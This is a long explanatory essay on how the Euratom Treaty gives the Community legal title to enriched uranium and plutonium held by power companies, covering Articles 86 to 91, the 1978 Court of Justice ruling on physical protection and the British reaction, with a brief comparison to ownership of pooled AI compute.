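# Legal title without possession: Euratom's ownership of nuclear material and what it suggests about pooled AI compute

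## What is Euratom, and what does it own?

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is an international organisation that governs civil nuclear energy in the member states of the European Union. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed its founding treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, and it began work on 1 January 1958. It funds nuclear research, sets radiation-protection standards, oversees the supply of nuclear fuel and inspects nuclear sites. It also legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that power companies in the EU use, although the companies pay for the material, keep it on their own sites and burn it in their reactors.

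For nearly seventy years, Euratom has owned nuclear material that it does not hold. Governments that pay jointly for AI computing hardware could also end up owning hardware they don't hold, and would want to know beforehand how much say over it their ownership would give them.

### The organisation and who acts for it

The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), or Euratom Treaty, is Euratom's founding text as later amended. Article 184 gives the Community legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. According to CVCE's *The Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, a summary from a Luxembourg research centre on the history of European integration, the Community is strictly limited to civil uses of nuclear energy and was set up for an unlimited time, whereas the older coal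 and steel treaty ran for fifty years.

Euratom is legally separate from the EU. In practice, the two have the same members and are run by the same institutions, as European Sources Online's *Understanding the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom)* (2017) notes. Under Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty, the EU's rules on its institutions, its courts and the withdrawal of member states also apply to Euratom. The United Kingdom gave notice to leave both organisations in a single letter, and left both on 31 January 2020. Article 106a also provides that the EU treaties do not derogate from the Euratom Treaty, so a nuclear rule from 1957 does not give way merely because EU law has since changed.

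The European Commission, the EU's executive, does most of the day-to-day work. It represents the Community as a property owner and in court. It also runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use, under a regulation that took effect on 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, takes the larger decisions. A qualified majority of the Council can add materials to the list of what Euratom owns, but adjusting the ownership rules themselves requires unanimity. The European Parliament has only a right to be consulted on such an adjustment. The Court of Justice rules on what the Treaty means and hears appeals from companies that the Commission has penalised.

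The fifth body, the Euratom Supply Agency, is unique to Euratom. It is meant to ensure a regular and fair supply of nuclear materials to all users in the Community. It has a first claim on nuclear material produced in the Community and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. The Agency has its own legal personality and finances but is not independent of the Commission, which appoints its Director General, issues directives to it and can veto its decisions.

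### One batch of uranium, from mine to reactor

The only nuclear materials Euratom owns are "special fissile materials". Article 197 of the Euratom Treaty defines these as plutonium-239, uranium-233, enriched uranium (uranium with a larger share of uranium-235 or uranium-233 than natural uranium has), and anything that contains one of these isotopes.

Isotopes are variants of one element that differ in weight. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, and about 0.7% uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90% for a typical weapon. Reactors produce plutonium-239 and uranium-233, which hardly occur in nature.

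The Treaty sets no minimum level of enrichment. Uranium counts as enriched if its ratio of uranium-235 and uranium-233 to uranium-238 is higher than the natural ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, so material enriched to 0.8% falls under the definition, as does weapons-grade material. The definition expressly excludes "source materials", which are natural uranium, depleted uranium (with less uranium-235 than natural uranium) and thorium. Without this exclusion, natural uranium could arguably count as a substance containing a listed isotope, because it contains some uranium-235.

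The path of 100 kilograms of uranium from a Canadian mine shows where Euratom's ownership begins. Canada supplied 37% of the natural uranium that EU power companies received in 2025, according to the Euratom Supply Agency, and mines inside the EU supplied none. A mill near the mine turns the ore into uranium oxide powder. A conversion plant, perhaps one owned by the French company Orano, then turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when gently heated. Up to this point the uranium is source material, and national law decides who owns it, usually the power company that bought it.

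The hexafluoride then goes to an enrichment plant. Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* describes how the company, a large European enricher, receives natural uranium from suppliers in this form and heats the containers. Centrifuges spin the gas, and the slightly lighter molecules that carry uranium-235 collect nearer the middle. The Supply Agency's figures show that 14,139 tonnes of uranium feed yielded 1,863 tonnes of enriched uranium for EU power companies in 2025. At that rate, the 100 kilograms become about 13 kilograms of uranium enriched to roughly 4% uranium-235 and about 87 kilograms of depleted "tails" with around 0.2%.

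The Community now owns the 13 kilograms of enriched uranium but not the 87 kilograms of depleted uranium. Read literally, Article 197 means that ownership changes inside the enrichment machinery, at the first point where the gas contains a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium does. No sale takes place, and the uranium doesn't have to leave the building.

If the power company buys its enrichment abroad, the material becomes Community property when it is imported. Russian plants, for example, did 23% of the enrichment work for EU companies in 2025. Uranium that a foreign customer sends to the EU for enrichment and then takes home never becomes Community property, because Article 75 exempts it from the ownership rules.

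A fuel factory next presses the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal tubes, which the power company loads into a reactor. Fuel loaded in the EU in 2025 had an average enrichment of 4.15%. Nearly all the rest was uranium-238, the source of the plutonium. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays, mostly within an hour or two, into neptunium-239. Over the following days, the neptunium decays into plutonium-239. Some of this plutonium splits in the reactor and adds to its heat. The remainder is still in the fuel when the operator removes it a few years later, by which time plutonium makes up roughly 1% of the heavy metal. For the 13 kilograms in this example, that is a little over 100 grams. Nobody bought this plutonium, and extracting it requires a shielded chemical plant, but it is special fissile material and has been Community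 property since it formed.

Some countries treat spent fuel as waste, while others have the plutonium separated and mixed with depleted uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX. The Supply Agency reports that reactors in France and the Netherlands took in MOX containing 8,200 kilograms of plutonium in 2025, 18% more than the year before. Some of the 87 kilograms of tails may end up in MOX. Any substance containing plutonium-239 is special fissile material, so depleted uranium that a company owned in storage seems to become Community property once a factory blends it into MOX.

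### Why the line falls at enrichment

Euratom's ownership is limited for political as well as physical reasons. France wanted Euratom to own all fissile materials and monopolise their supply, arguing that this would guarantee equal access and effective control over use. West Germany objected because it wanted room for its own industry. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* also attributes a less public motive to France, which was to stop Germany from building an independent atomic industry and to secure cheap material for French plants. In Paris on 19 and 20 February 1957, the heads of government and foreign ministers of the six founding states agreed to limit Euratom's ownership under the Treaty to the "special" fissile materials, which are the closest to use in a bomb.

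### Title, possession and use

Title is legal ownership of a thing, no matter who holds it. Possession is physically holding it. Use is putting it to work, which for fuel means using it up.

A leased car shows how title can be separated from possession and use. The leasing company has title, while the driver has possession and use. If the driver lends the car to a brother for the weekend, possession and use pass to the brother, but the company keeps title. If the company sells its fleet to a competitor, title passes to the competitor, and the driver may notice only a new name on the monthly bill. During the lease, the owner's title is undisputed, but the owner has no say in where the car goes each day. The owner's control comes largely from the contract, which caps mileage and sets a servicing schedule.

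A nuclear power company is in roughly the same position as the driver of a leased car. The Euratom Treaty gives the holder of special fissile materials an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the Treaty's other obligations. The comparison starts to fail with "consumption", because a leasing company gets back a car it can sell, while a reactor destroys most of the uranium-235 that made the fuel worth buying and leaves spent fuel that is intensely radioactive and expensive to look after.

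Three words are too few to describe who has what, so lawyers often use a longer list. The *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (2012) describes Tony Honoré as internationally known for his work on ownership. His 1961 essay divided full ownership into eleven "incidents", the entitlements and burdens that normally come with being an owner. The right-hand column below applies them to the leased car.

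| Incident | What it covers | Who has it during a car lease |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Exclusive physical control of the thing | The driver |
| Use | Personal use and enjoyment | The driver, within the contract |
| Management | Deciding who may use the thing, and how | Split: the contract sets limits, the driver decides the rest |
| Income | Money earned by letting others use the thing | The leasing company |
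| Capital | Power to sell, consume or destroy the thing | The leasing company |
| Security | Protection against having the thing taken away | The leasing company; the driver until the lease ends |
| Transmissibility | Passing the interest on to heirs or successors | The leasing company |
| Absence of term | An interest with no expiry date | The leasing company |
| Duty to prevent harm | Not using the thing to injure others, or letting others do so | Mostly the driver |
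| Liability to execution | Creditors can seize the thing for the owner's debts | The leasing company |
| Residuarity | Getting rights back when someone else's lesser interest ends | The leasing company |

On Honoré's account, someone can lack several of the eleven incidents of ownership and still be the owner, so the person who owns a thing may not be the one who decides what happens to it. Management is the incident that matters most for control, and the parties to the car lease divide it more finely than any other.

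Calling all of these "rights" can mislead. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’*, a later article that reads Honoré alongside the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, argues that the bundle is a mixture of rights, privileges, powers and immunities, each matched by a duty, a liability or some other position on another person's side. That gives a stricter test of ownership than whether the claimed owner "has" the material. Someone else must owe the owner something because of it, or the owner must be able to change someone else's legal position.

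Everyday language in the industry follows the Treaty only loosely. Even the Supply Agency, itself a Community body, refers on its market page to inventories "owned by EU utilities", equivalent to 42,522 tonnes of natural uranium at the end of 2025. These inventories include fresh reactor fuel, which is ordinarily enriched uranium and therefore the property of the Community under the Treaty. The page is a market survey and not a legal opinion, so its wording proves little about the law.

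### The same question about compute

In AI policy, compute means the specialised chips and data centres on which companies and governments train and run AI models. A cluster is a large group of these chips, often many thousands, with fast connections between them so that a single job can run across all of them. The operator runs the cluster day to day. It employs the staff, issues user accounts, maintains the software and manages the queue that determines whose job runs next. Compute is pooled when several states or bodies pay for it and share it under common rules. Suppose an international body held legal title to every chip in such a pool, as the Community holds title to enriched uranium, while a company or national laboratory acted as operator. Would that title let the body decide which models people train on the chips, or stop a job it objected to?

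## What do Articles 86 to 91 give the owner and leave to the holder?

Euratom's ownership rules fill less than a page of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*. They are the six articles of Chapter 8, which rely heavily on the two chapters before it, on supply (Articles 52 to 76) and safeguards (Articles 77 to 85). The wording has hardly changed since 1957. CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (1957), an early English translation of the text the six founders signed, uses "fissionable" instead of "fissile" and "enterprise" instead of "undertaking", but it gives the same rights to the same parties.

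### Article 86: what the Community owns

Article 86 provides that "special fissile materials shall be the property of the Community." This ownership covers material that a Member State, person or undertaking produces or imports and that is subject to Euratom safeguards.

Title passes automatically, without a signed transfer or an entry in a register. Vassanelli (1969), in *Euratom*, a law-review study of the Community's powers, concluded that the Community becomes the owner even of material it does not know exists. If a laboratory separates a gram of plutonium and fails to report it, the gram is still Community property. Ownership therefore does not help Euratom find material. Euratom needs the reports and inspections provided for in the safeguards chapter to do that.

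Foreign customers' uranium that Article 75 exempts from Community ownership is still under safeguards while it is in the EU. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2006 that enrichment counts as "processing" under that article, according to Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006).

Defence material is exempt from both safeguards and Community ownership. Under Article 84, safeguards may not cover material meant for defence while it is being specially processed for that purpose, or once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. Since Article 86 reaches only material under safeguards, the plutonium in a French warhead does not belong to the Community. Mathijsen, then a legal adviser to Euratom but writing in a personal capacity, wrote in *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom* (1961) that Euratom's property rights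 extend only as far as its power to control.

The negotiators had foreseen that Community ownership would complicate military use. CVCE's *Note sur la propriété des matières fissiles dans l'Euratom* (1957) reproduces a paper that the secretariat of the Euratom negotiations wrote on 1 February 1957, less than three weeks before the Paris agreement on ownership. France was pressing hardest for Community ownership, and the secretariat remarked that this did the French some credit, given these complications. A nuclear explosion would destroy Community property, so somebody would have to compensate the Community. Bombs in storage would contain Community property, which would escape the Community's control once the bombs became operational. Chapter 8 has no rule on compensation and needs none, because the final text leaves the material outside Community ownership.

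The same paper records supporters' reasons for Community ownership. The United States and Britain based their own controls on ownership, so a similar European system might persuade the Americans to let Euratom's checks replace their own on the fuel they supplied. The German socialists, who had opposed the European Defence Community (a failed plan for a joint army), had also made Community ownership their condition for supporting Euratom. The secretariat thought perhaps the strongest argument was that the Community's title would remain a legal basis for control however the technology changed. Without it, technical progress could soon make safeguards designed for the methods of 1957 useless, and the governments would have to negotiate again.

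Under Article 86, the Community still owns material under outdated safeguards, because that material is still legally subject to them. It has no title to material that isn't subject to safeguards at all.

It is also hard to say exactly where the defence exclusion starts. Vassanelli pointed out that Article 84 does not define when special processing for defence begins or ends, and that scientists could disagree about it. It is just as unclear whether the exclusion covers material held in a military store without an operational plan, or material that later leaves such a store. Vassanelli was writing about inspection, but title depends on safeguards, so where it is unclear whether safeguards apply, it is also unclear who owns the plutonium.

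The Court of Justice later held that the Treaty does not apply to military installations. According to an abstract on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the Commission had complained that Britain did not inform it of plans to decommission a military reactor in London. The case concerned radioactive waste and did not settle any question of title, but the ruling makes a narrow reading of the defence exclusion harder to defend.

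Read literally, the rules allow a Member State to end the Community's ownership of a batch of plutonium by sending it for weapons processing, and Chapter 8 does not require the government to ask first. The Community's title does not prevent this, though an arms-control treaty or a promise to a foreign supplier may.

### Article 87: what the holder may do

Article 87 gives Member States, persons and undertakings the "unlimited right of use and consumption" of special fissile materials. The early English translation, "the widest rights", conveys the meaning better because the rest of the sentence limits the right. The right covers only material that has "properly come into" the holder's possession. It is also subject to the holder's other obligations under the Treaty, particularly those on safeguards, the Supply Agency's right of option, and health and safety.

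Within those limits, a power company can do everything with its fuel that matters commercially. It decides when to load and remove the fuel and how hard to run the reactor, and it keeps the money from selling the electricity. It needs a national operating licence, but not permission from the fuel's owner.

The Treaty does not define "properly". The natural reading is that the holder must have obtained the material by a route the Treaty allows, such as a supply contract that the Agency has concluded. Suppose a company smuggles enriched uranium into Belgium. The Community owns the uranium as soon as it crosses the border, because Article 86 has no condition about how material arrives. The company has possession but no right of use. The Community therefore has much fuller rights over the smuggled uranium, which nobody else has a lawful claim to use, than over uranium held by an ordinary power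 company.

Article 87 does not list selling among the holder's rights. Mathijsen thought the most important consequence of Community ownership was that holders cannot sell the material or give it away as their own, and that Euratom could reclaim it as owner if someone sent it abroad without authorisation. One company can still supply fuel to another, but it transfers only the right to use and consume the fuel. Likewise, under Article 57, the Agency acquires "rights to use and consume" when it exercises its option over material that the Community already owns, but acquires ownership when it exercises the option over natural uranium.

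Despite their "unlimited" right of use, companies that produce special fissile material, for example by separating plutonium from spent fuel, have limited choices about what to do with it. Article 62 leaves the material in their possession so that they can store it with the Agency's authorisation, use it for their own needs, or make it available to a directly connected undertaking in the Community for a programme that the Commission knows about. Exports must go through the Agency, with the Commission's authorisation.

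Under the safeguards obligation, the user chooses what the nuclear material is for, whereas an owner who lends something out can normally restrict its use. Article 77 requires the Commission to check that nobody diverts the material from its intended uses "as declared by the users". Article 84 prohibits discrimination in safeguards on the basis of intended use. Article 52 similarly prevents the Agency from favouring one purpose over another, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions. Vassanelli noticed the strange result that a Member State would apparently be in breach if it declared a military use and then switched to a peaceful one without telling the Commission.

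The Commission can sometimes take material from its holder. Under Article 80, it can require a holder to deposit surplus material in a store under Commission supervision, if the material is a by-product or was recovered from earlier use and is neither in use nor ready for use. The holder can have it back on request. Only the Article 83 penalties for breaking the safeguards rules allow the Commission to remove material without having to return it on request.

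### Articles 88 and 89: an account in which the owner cannot lose

Under Article 88, the Supply Agency acts as bookkeeper, keeping a Special Fissile Materials Financial Account in the name of the Community. Article 86 gives the Community, a separate legal person, title to the material, although Vassanelli describes the Agency as holding title.

Article 89 turns each transfer of material into a debt, recorded in an account. Without this account, a power company that paid a foreign supplier for enriched uranium would lose its property at the border and get nothing for it. The Community would acquire a large stock of valuable fuel for free and then let companies burn it for free.

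If a company imports enriched uranium worth €50 million, the uranium becomes Community property, so the Agency credits the company with €50 million and debits the Community, as if the Community had bought the uranium but not yet paid for it. Because the Community leaves the uranium with the company, the Agency also makes the opposite entry, debiting the company €50 million and crediting the Community. The two entries cancel, so the company and the Community owe each other nothing. The company has paid its supplier and has the fuel, and the Community has title.

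Now suppose that the market price falls and the uranium is worth only €40 million. The company no longer needs it and returns it to the Community. The Agency credits the company with the current value, and the account looks like this:

| Event | Credit to the company | Credit to the Community | Balance |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Import: title passes to the Community | €50m | – | Community owes €50m |
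| The Community leaves the uranium with the company | – | €50m | Nobody owes anything |
| The price falls | – | – | Nobody owes anything |
| The company returns the uranium | €40m | – | Community owes €40m |

The Community pays the company €40 million for uranium worth €40 million. The company paid its supplier €50 million, so it bears the whole €10 million loss. If the price had risen to €60 million, the company would have made a €10 million profit.

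Article 89(2) determines the size of the final credit: changes in value must cause no loss or gain to the Community and must fall on the holder. If the Agency credited the company with the original €50 million, the Community would pay €50 million for uranium worth €40 million, a loss the article rules out.

If the company burns the fuel instead, the balance stays at zero. Most of what the Community owned is gone, but no money has passed to or from the Community. The Agency would make another pair of entries for the plutonium that forms in the reactor, and these would also cancel out. Spent fuel may well have a negative value, because someone has to pay to store it. Article 89 has no express rule for this, but under the principle that losses fall on the holder, the company would probably bear the cost.

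When the Community supplies the uranium itself, however, the company has no import to be credited for. It is only debited for the material placed at its disposal, so it owes €50 million. It still owes €10 million if it returns the uranium after the price has dropped to €40 million, and the full €50 million if it burns all of it. Economically, this is a sale on credit. The Community is still protected from price changes, but it runs the risk that the company goes bankrupt before paying.

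Under Article 89, whoever holds the material bears the risk that its price will change. Once the company has handed the uranium back, the Community is both owner and holder, so it would bear the loss if the value fell further to €30 million. When the Agency trades in uranium for its own account, Article 89(4) treats it like any other undertaking, so it keeps its gains and bears its losses. A car-leasing company is usually much more exposed to price changes than the Community, because it has to sell the cars that come back and loses money if second-hand prices have dropped.

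Either side can demand immediate payment of what the other owes, so a power company that returned €40 million of uranium could ask for its €40 million straight away. Article 89 sets out how to record a return, but Chapter 8 does not oblige the Community to accept one. If it did, every holder in Europe would have a guaranteed buyer at the market price.

The Treaty prescribes all of these entries, whether or not the Agency has ever made them. They are good evidence that the drafters did not intend ownership as an investment. Vassanelli observed that users kept "all economic controls" over the material, and that these controls ultimately determined whether ownership was an advantage or a disadvantage. Mathijsen concluded from the account that the Community's property rights were essentially administrative.

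### Article 90: changing the rules without a new treaty

Governments normally amend the Euratom Treaty through the EU's revision procedure, which requires every Member State to ratify the change. Article 90 allows the Council to adjust the ownership rules by unanimous vote, without national ratification, "where new circumstances so require".

A Member State can ask for an adjustment, and the Commission must examine the request. But the Council can act only on a Commission proposal, and the article does not require the Commission to make one. The Commission and every national government can therefore each block a change. This protects the Community's title from a majority that wants to weaken it. It also protects holders, because a single government that is satisfied with its power companies' position can stop the Community from gaining more say over their fuel.

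How much the Council could change is less certain. Article 90 covers the provisions of Chapter 8 "relating to the Community's right of ownership", but Article 2(f), which lists the exercise of that right among the Community's tasks, is outside that chapter. The Council could probably rewrite the account or narrow the range of material that the Community owns. Abolishing Community ownership altogether would leave Article 2(f) with nothing to refer to, so it seems more likely to require treaty revision.

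The Council does not appear to have used the power to change anything of substance. The current articles differ from the 1957 translation only in vocabulary. According to an analysis in the archive of Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, written shortly before the Treaty of Nice took effect in 2003, nobody had ever amended the Euratom Treaty "as to substance".

### Article 91: reactors and everything else

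Under Article 91, national law governs the ownership of everything Chapter 8 does not give to the Community. That includes reactors, enrichment plants, storage buildings, natural uranium and depleted tails. A single fuel rod seems to fall under two systems, since the Community owns the enriched pellets while national law determines who owns the metal tube around them.

The Community thus owns the fuel but none of the equipment needed to use it. If a power company sells a reactor with fuel in the core, national law governs the sale of the reactor, and the fuel belongs to the Community before and after the sale. A company can also close the reactor permanently without involving the Community's property rights. Chapter 8 does not give the Community a right to enter the building where its fuel is kept. Commission inspectors enter under Article 81, in the safeguards chapter.

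### Honoré's incidents under the Treaty

National law also matters because the Treaty never defines "property". Vassanelli, following an earlier article by the lawyer Bohm, argued that Community ownership had none of the legal characteristics of traditional ownership and made sense only in relation to the law of the Member States. The table below takes a narrower approach and assigns each of Honoré's eleven incidents according to the Treaty's articles.

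The Community looks most like an ordinary owner in residuarity, the right to get the thing back in the end. But the holder's right has no end date, and the holder normally uses up the valuable part of the material, so the Community is left owning spent fuel in the power company's storage pond.

Chapter 8 has no rule on liability to execution, the incident of ownership that concerns creditors. Mathijsen found one in the separate Protocol on Privileges and Immunities, under which no authority may seize Community property without the permission of the Court of Justice. A power company's creditors therefore cannot have the fuel seized without the Court's permission, a practical effect of Community title that is unrelated to how anyone uses the fuel.

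The entry for income is based on the fact that no article requires the holder to pay rent to the Community. Article 89 also gives the holder any rise in the material's value.

| Incident | Who has it | Basis in the Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Holder | Articles 62 and 87; the Commission can require the deposit of surplus material (80) or withdraw material as a penalty (83) |
| Use | Holder | Article 87 |
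| Management | Shared | The holder chooses and declares the use (77, 87); the Agency has powers over supply to others (52, 57, 62) |
| Income | Holder | No article provides for rent; gains in value go to the holder (89) |
| Capital | Shared | The holder may consume the material (87) and bears gains and losses (89), but cannot sell the Community's title (86) |
| Security | Shared | Changing the Community's right takes a unanimous Council (90), but the right ends when material goes to defence use (84, 86); the holder can lose material as a penalty (83) |
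| Transmissibility | Not settled | Rights of use can pass through the Agency (57); Chapter 8 has no rule on successors |
| Absence of term | Shared | Neither the Community's title (86) nor the holder's right of use (87) has an expiry date |
| Duty to prevent harm | Holder | Health and safety obligations (87) |
| Liability to execution | Not settled | No rule in Chapter 8; the protocol on immunities restricts seizure |
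| Residuarity | Community | Title outlasts the holder's right (86) and the account provides for returns (89), but Chapter 8 sets no date for giving material back |

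## Is the Community's ownership more than a formality?

In 1961, Mathijsen concluded that the Community's property rights were essentially "of an administrative nature". The European Court of Justice's Ruling 1/78 (1978; in Latvian translation, *Nolēmums 1/78*) found much more in them, holding that the Community could respond to unforeseen dangers because it owned special fissile materials. Read in its widest sense, the ruling would let the Community tell a power company to move its fuel to a safer building simply because the Community owns the fuel. On Mathijsen's view, the company could reply that the owner keeps the records while the holder decides where the fuel goes.

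### What Mathijsen left the owner

Mathijsen wondered what the Community's right could mean "when all the attributes of property belong to others". He gave a political explanation, that private ownership of nuclear material seemed unacceptable when the governments drafted the Treaty, and that in all other countries, even the United States, the material belonged to the government. Naming the Community as owner allowed the six founding states to make ownership public without leaving the material to six separate governments.

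He still accepted that title stops holders from selling the material as their own, lets Euratom reclaim unauthorised exports and protects the material from seizure. Whether these effects are minor depends on how far other rules would produce them anyway.

Suppose a Belgian company secretly sells half a tonne of enriched uranium to a trader outside the EU. The company has broken the supply rules, since only the Supply Agency may conclude such a contract, and the export rules, since the Commission did not authorise the shipment. Neither breach depends on who owns the uranium. But the Treaty binds the company and not the trader, so to get the uranium back, the Community needs an argument that works against the trader. Ownership provides one, because the Community can say that the company did not own what it sold.

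The Community's claim to the uranium may still fail. Courts usually decide who owns a movable thing under the law of the place where it was at the time of the sale. If the company shipped the uranium to the trader's country before selling it, and that country protects good-faith buyers, the Community could lose its ownership there. Its title is most secure while the uranium is inside the EU, where it needs the title least because it has other legal tools.

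The protection from seizure does depend on title, because the protocol on immunities covers the Community's property but not that of bankrupt power companies.

All these effects pass the stricter test of ownership drawn from Hohfeld, because each changes somebody else's legal position. The company lacks the power to sell the uranium, the trader may have to return it, and the company's creditors cannot seize it on their own. So when Mathijsen calls the title "administrative", the word can't mean that it has no legal effect. He took the word from the financial account, and he seems to have meant that the title helps a public body manage a stock of material without giving it an ordinary owner's financial stake. He also used the idea to argue that a foreign lender could keep its own property right in uranium leased to the Community.

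None of this affects what happens inside a reactor or a fuel store. A company that never sells or exports its fuel and never goes bankrupt may run for forty years without having to deal with the Community as owner.

### Why Belgium went to court

In 1977 and 1978, governments met at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body in Vienna, to negotiate a convention to protect civil nuclear material against theft and sabotage. The draft allowed only states to join and would have obliged them to guard material in storage and transport, make its theft a crime and extradite suspects.

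Belgium wanted to know whether it could join without the Community. Under Article 103 of the Euratom Treaty, a Member State must show the Commission any draft agreement with outsiders on matters the Treaty covers. If the Commission objects, the state cannot go ahead until it has met the objections or complied with a ruling from the European Court of Justice. Belgium applied to the Court on 7 June 1978. It asked five questions about the supply of nuclear materials, their free movement between Member States and the practical effects of the Community's joining, but none about ownership.

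The Court ruled on 14 November 1978 that Member States could join only if the Community joined alongside them, for the matters within its own powers. It found two reasons for this before it discussed ownership. If the states took on duties for imports, exports, storage and transport by themselves, they would intrude on the Community's exclusive powers over supply and disturb its safeguards. Some participants had argued that safeguards only check whether users do what they have declared, which is close to Mathijsen's description of Euratom's system as mainly a "conformity-control". The Court found this reading too narrow and held that safeguards could include physical protection.

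### Paragraphs 24 to 30

The European Court of Justice began its discussion of ownership by remarking, in paragraph 24, that the Commission and the Council had apparently almost ignored the subject when they discussed the convention with each other. The Commission then raised it repeatedly during the proceedings, and the Court agreed that it bore directly on the problem.

Ownership was one of the main subjects of the Euratom negotiations, and in paragraph 25 the Court described Articles 86 and 87 as the compromise that ended the disagreement. France had also offered concessions on the supply monopoly. According to CVCE, it was willing to let a Member State buy abroad if Euratom had too little material, charged too much, or offered terms that differed from those on the world market. The ownership dispute still lasted until January 1957. Negotiators who settle a dispute this late often leave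 the hardest point vague, which may be why Chapter 8 lists no powers for the owner but gives the holder "unlimited" ones.

In paragraph 26, the Court also held that it did not need to define the boundary between the powers that Article 86 reserves to the Community and the right of use and consumption that Article 87 guarantees to holders. A power company would care about this boundary more than anything else in the ruling.

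In paragraph 27, the Court said that whatever anyone uses the material for, the Community retains the exclusive prerogatives that make up the essential content of ownership, and ultimately keeps the right to dispose of the material. The Treaty gives rights of use to many holders so that they can exploit the material economically, but concentrates ownership in one public body. According to the Court, only that body can, within its own field, ensure that nuclear materials are managed in a way that protects the general interest. The Court found this confirmed by Article 87, which makes the holders' rights subject to their obligations under the Treaty.

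The right of disposal normally includes the right to sell a thing, give it away or destroy it. A power company destroys most of the valuable part of its fuel without asking the Community, as Article 87 entitles it to do. The Community's remaining right must therefore be mainly a say in who may receive the material, which is close to Mathijsen's point that holders cannot sell it as their own. The sceptic and the Court differ mainly in tone on this part of the question.

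The Court also called the right of disposal the foundation of the supply system, which is hard to accept as it stands. The Community owns enriched uranium but not natural uranium, yet the Supply Agency has the same exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for both. The supply system must therefore have another foundation, at least for natural uranium, and the obvious candidate is the supply chapter itself.

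The claim that only a public owner can protect the general interest has a similar weakness, since public bodies regulate things they don't own all the time, and Euratom was already doing so. Mathijsen described the health standards it issued in 1959, which obliged Member States to require prior authorisation before anyone used radioactive elements in medicine, food, cosmetics or toys. The Community did not own the toys. (By June 1961 only Germany had passed the necessary legislation, so regulation without ownership had its own troubles.)

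Paragraph 28 goes furthest beyond Mathijsen. The European Court of Justice reasoned that when a new requirement in the general interest arises, meeting it is first of all the owner's task. The Community was given ownership partly to prevent gaps in the law when such needs appear, so it can act as owner to deal with unforeseen situations coherently. The convention responded to new risks, so it concerned the Community as owner of the materials at risk.

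This matches what the negotiators' secretariat had thought was perhaps the strongest reason for Community ownership, that title would outlast changes in technology. The Court did not cite the secretariat's paper. It acknowledged that terrorist theft of plutonium was a much less vivid danger in 1957 than in 1978, and a drafter could not have written a rule for that kind of development.

Paragraph 29 concludes that the Treaty was meant to put the Community in a strong position, and that supply, safeguards and ownership are closely linked. The Community was therefore entitled to take part in a convention that would better protect its own property.

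The Community's ownership did not extend to everything the draft convention covered. The convention also applied to nuclear installations, which Article 91 leaves to national property law, and the Court accepted in paragraph 30 that it therefore concerned both Community property and property belonging to others. This limit matters for physical protection because protecting plutonium from theft largely depends on walls, locks, cameras and guards. Owning the plutonium does not give the Community ownership of the walls or authority over the guards.

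### How much of the ruling rests on ownership

Belgium would probably have received the same answer if Chapter 8 did not exist. The European Court of Justice had already found that the states would interfere with supply and safeguards, and either finding seems enough to require the Community's participation. The Court's formal answer to Belgium refers to the Community's "powers and jurisdiction" in general terms and does not mention ownership. Cambridge University Press lists the ruling as the European Court of Justice's *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1978), and the abstract covers only the power to conclude treaties.

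The seven paragraphs still matter. In summing up, the European Court of Justice said that the Community's exclusion would harm ownership as well as supply and safeguards (paragraph 33). In paragraph 36, it included the management of ownership among the Community's tasks in carrying out the convention. It added that the relevant parts of the Treaty, together with the convention, would provide an adequate legal basis for the measures needed. A Commission lawyer could cite this passage to support a rule that binds holders.

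But a Member State brought the case, and the dispute was about who could take part in treaty negotiations in Vienna. No power company was involved, and the Court did not have to decide whether the Community could give one an order. Requiring the owner to be a party to treaties about its property is very different from letting it tell the holder what to do with that property. Article 87 is an obstacle to the latter because it makes the holder's right subject to obligations under the Treaty, not to the owner's wishes. To bind a holder, the Community would presumably first have to adopt a regulation or decision, which requires a legal basis and a vote.

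The Treaty also has a gap-filling rule, Article 203, that does not depend on ownership. If the Community needs to act to attain one of its objectives and the Treaty has not provided the necessary powers, the Council can take the appropriate measures by unanimous vote. Paragraph 28 can be read in two ways, and the ruling contains language that fits both. On the cautious reading, title gives the Community a reason to use powers like those in Article 203. On the bolder reading, title is itself a power, and the Community might be able to act without unanimity.

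### The reaction in London and the result in Vienna

Britain had its own nuclear weapons and a large civil nuclear industry, so it had reason to worry about the bolder reading. In December 1978, David Stoddart, a member of parliament, asked what the ruling meant for the supply and movement of fissile materials and for the defence of nuclear establishments. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that the case was about one proposed convention and that the wider ramifications "may well not become clear for some time", according to Hansard (1978), the official record of the British parliament. A Foreign Office minister told another questioner that the convention would deal with an area outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Hansard, 1978).

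Benn gave a fuller answer in January (Hansard, 1979). He said the British government remained responsible for protecting nuclear materials used, stored or transported in the United Kingdom. The ruling meant that the Community had to be associated with the Member States if they accepted the convention, but its exact role was still undecided. Nobody had suggested amending the safeguards regulation. Benn did not mention ownership, although he had been asked who would be responsible for safeguarding and transporting the material from then on.

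After the government changed in May 1979, Stoddart asked again, this time referring expressly to the "ownership and movement of fissile materials". The new energy secretary, David Howell, answered in July that the issues were complex and that the government was still considering them (Hansard, 1979). Eight months after the ruling, one of the Community's two nuclear-weapon states had neither said publicly what it thought the Community's ownership entailed nor changed anything because of it.

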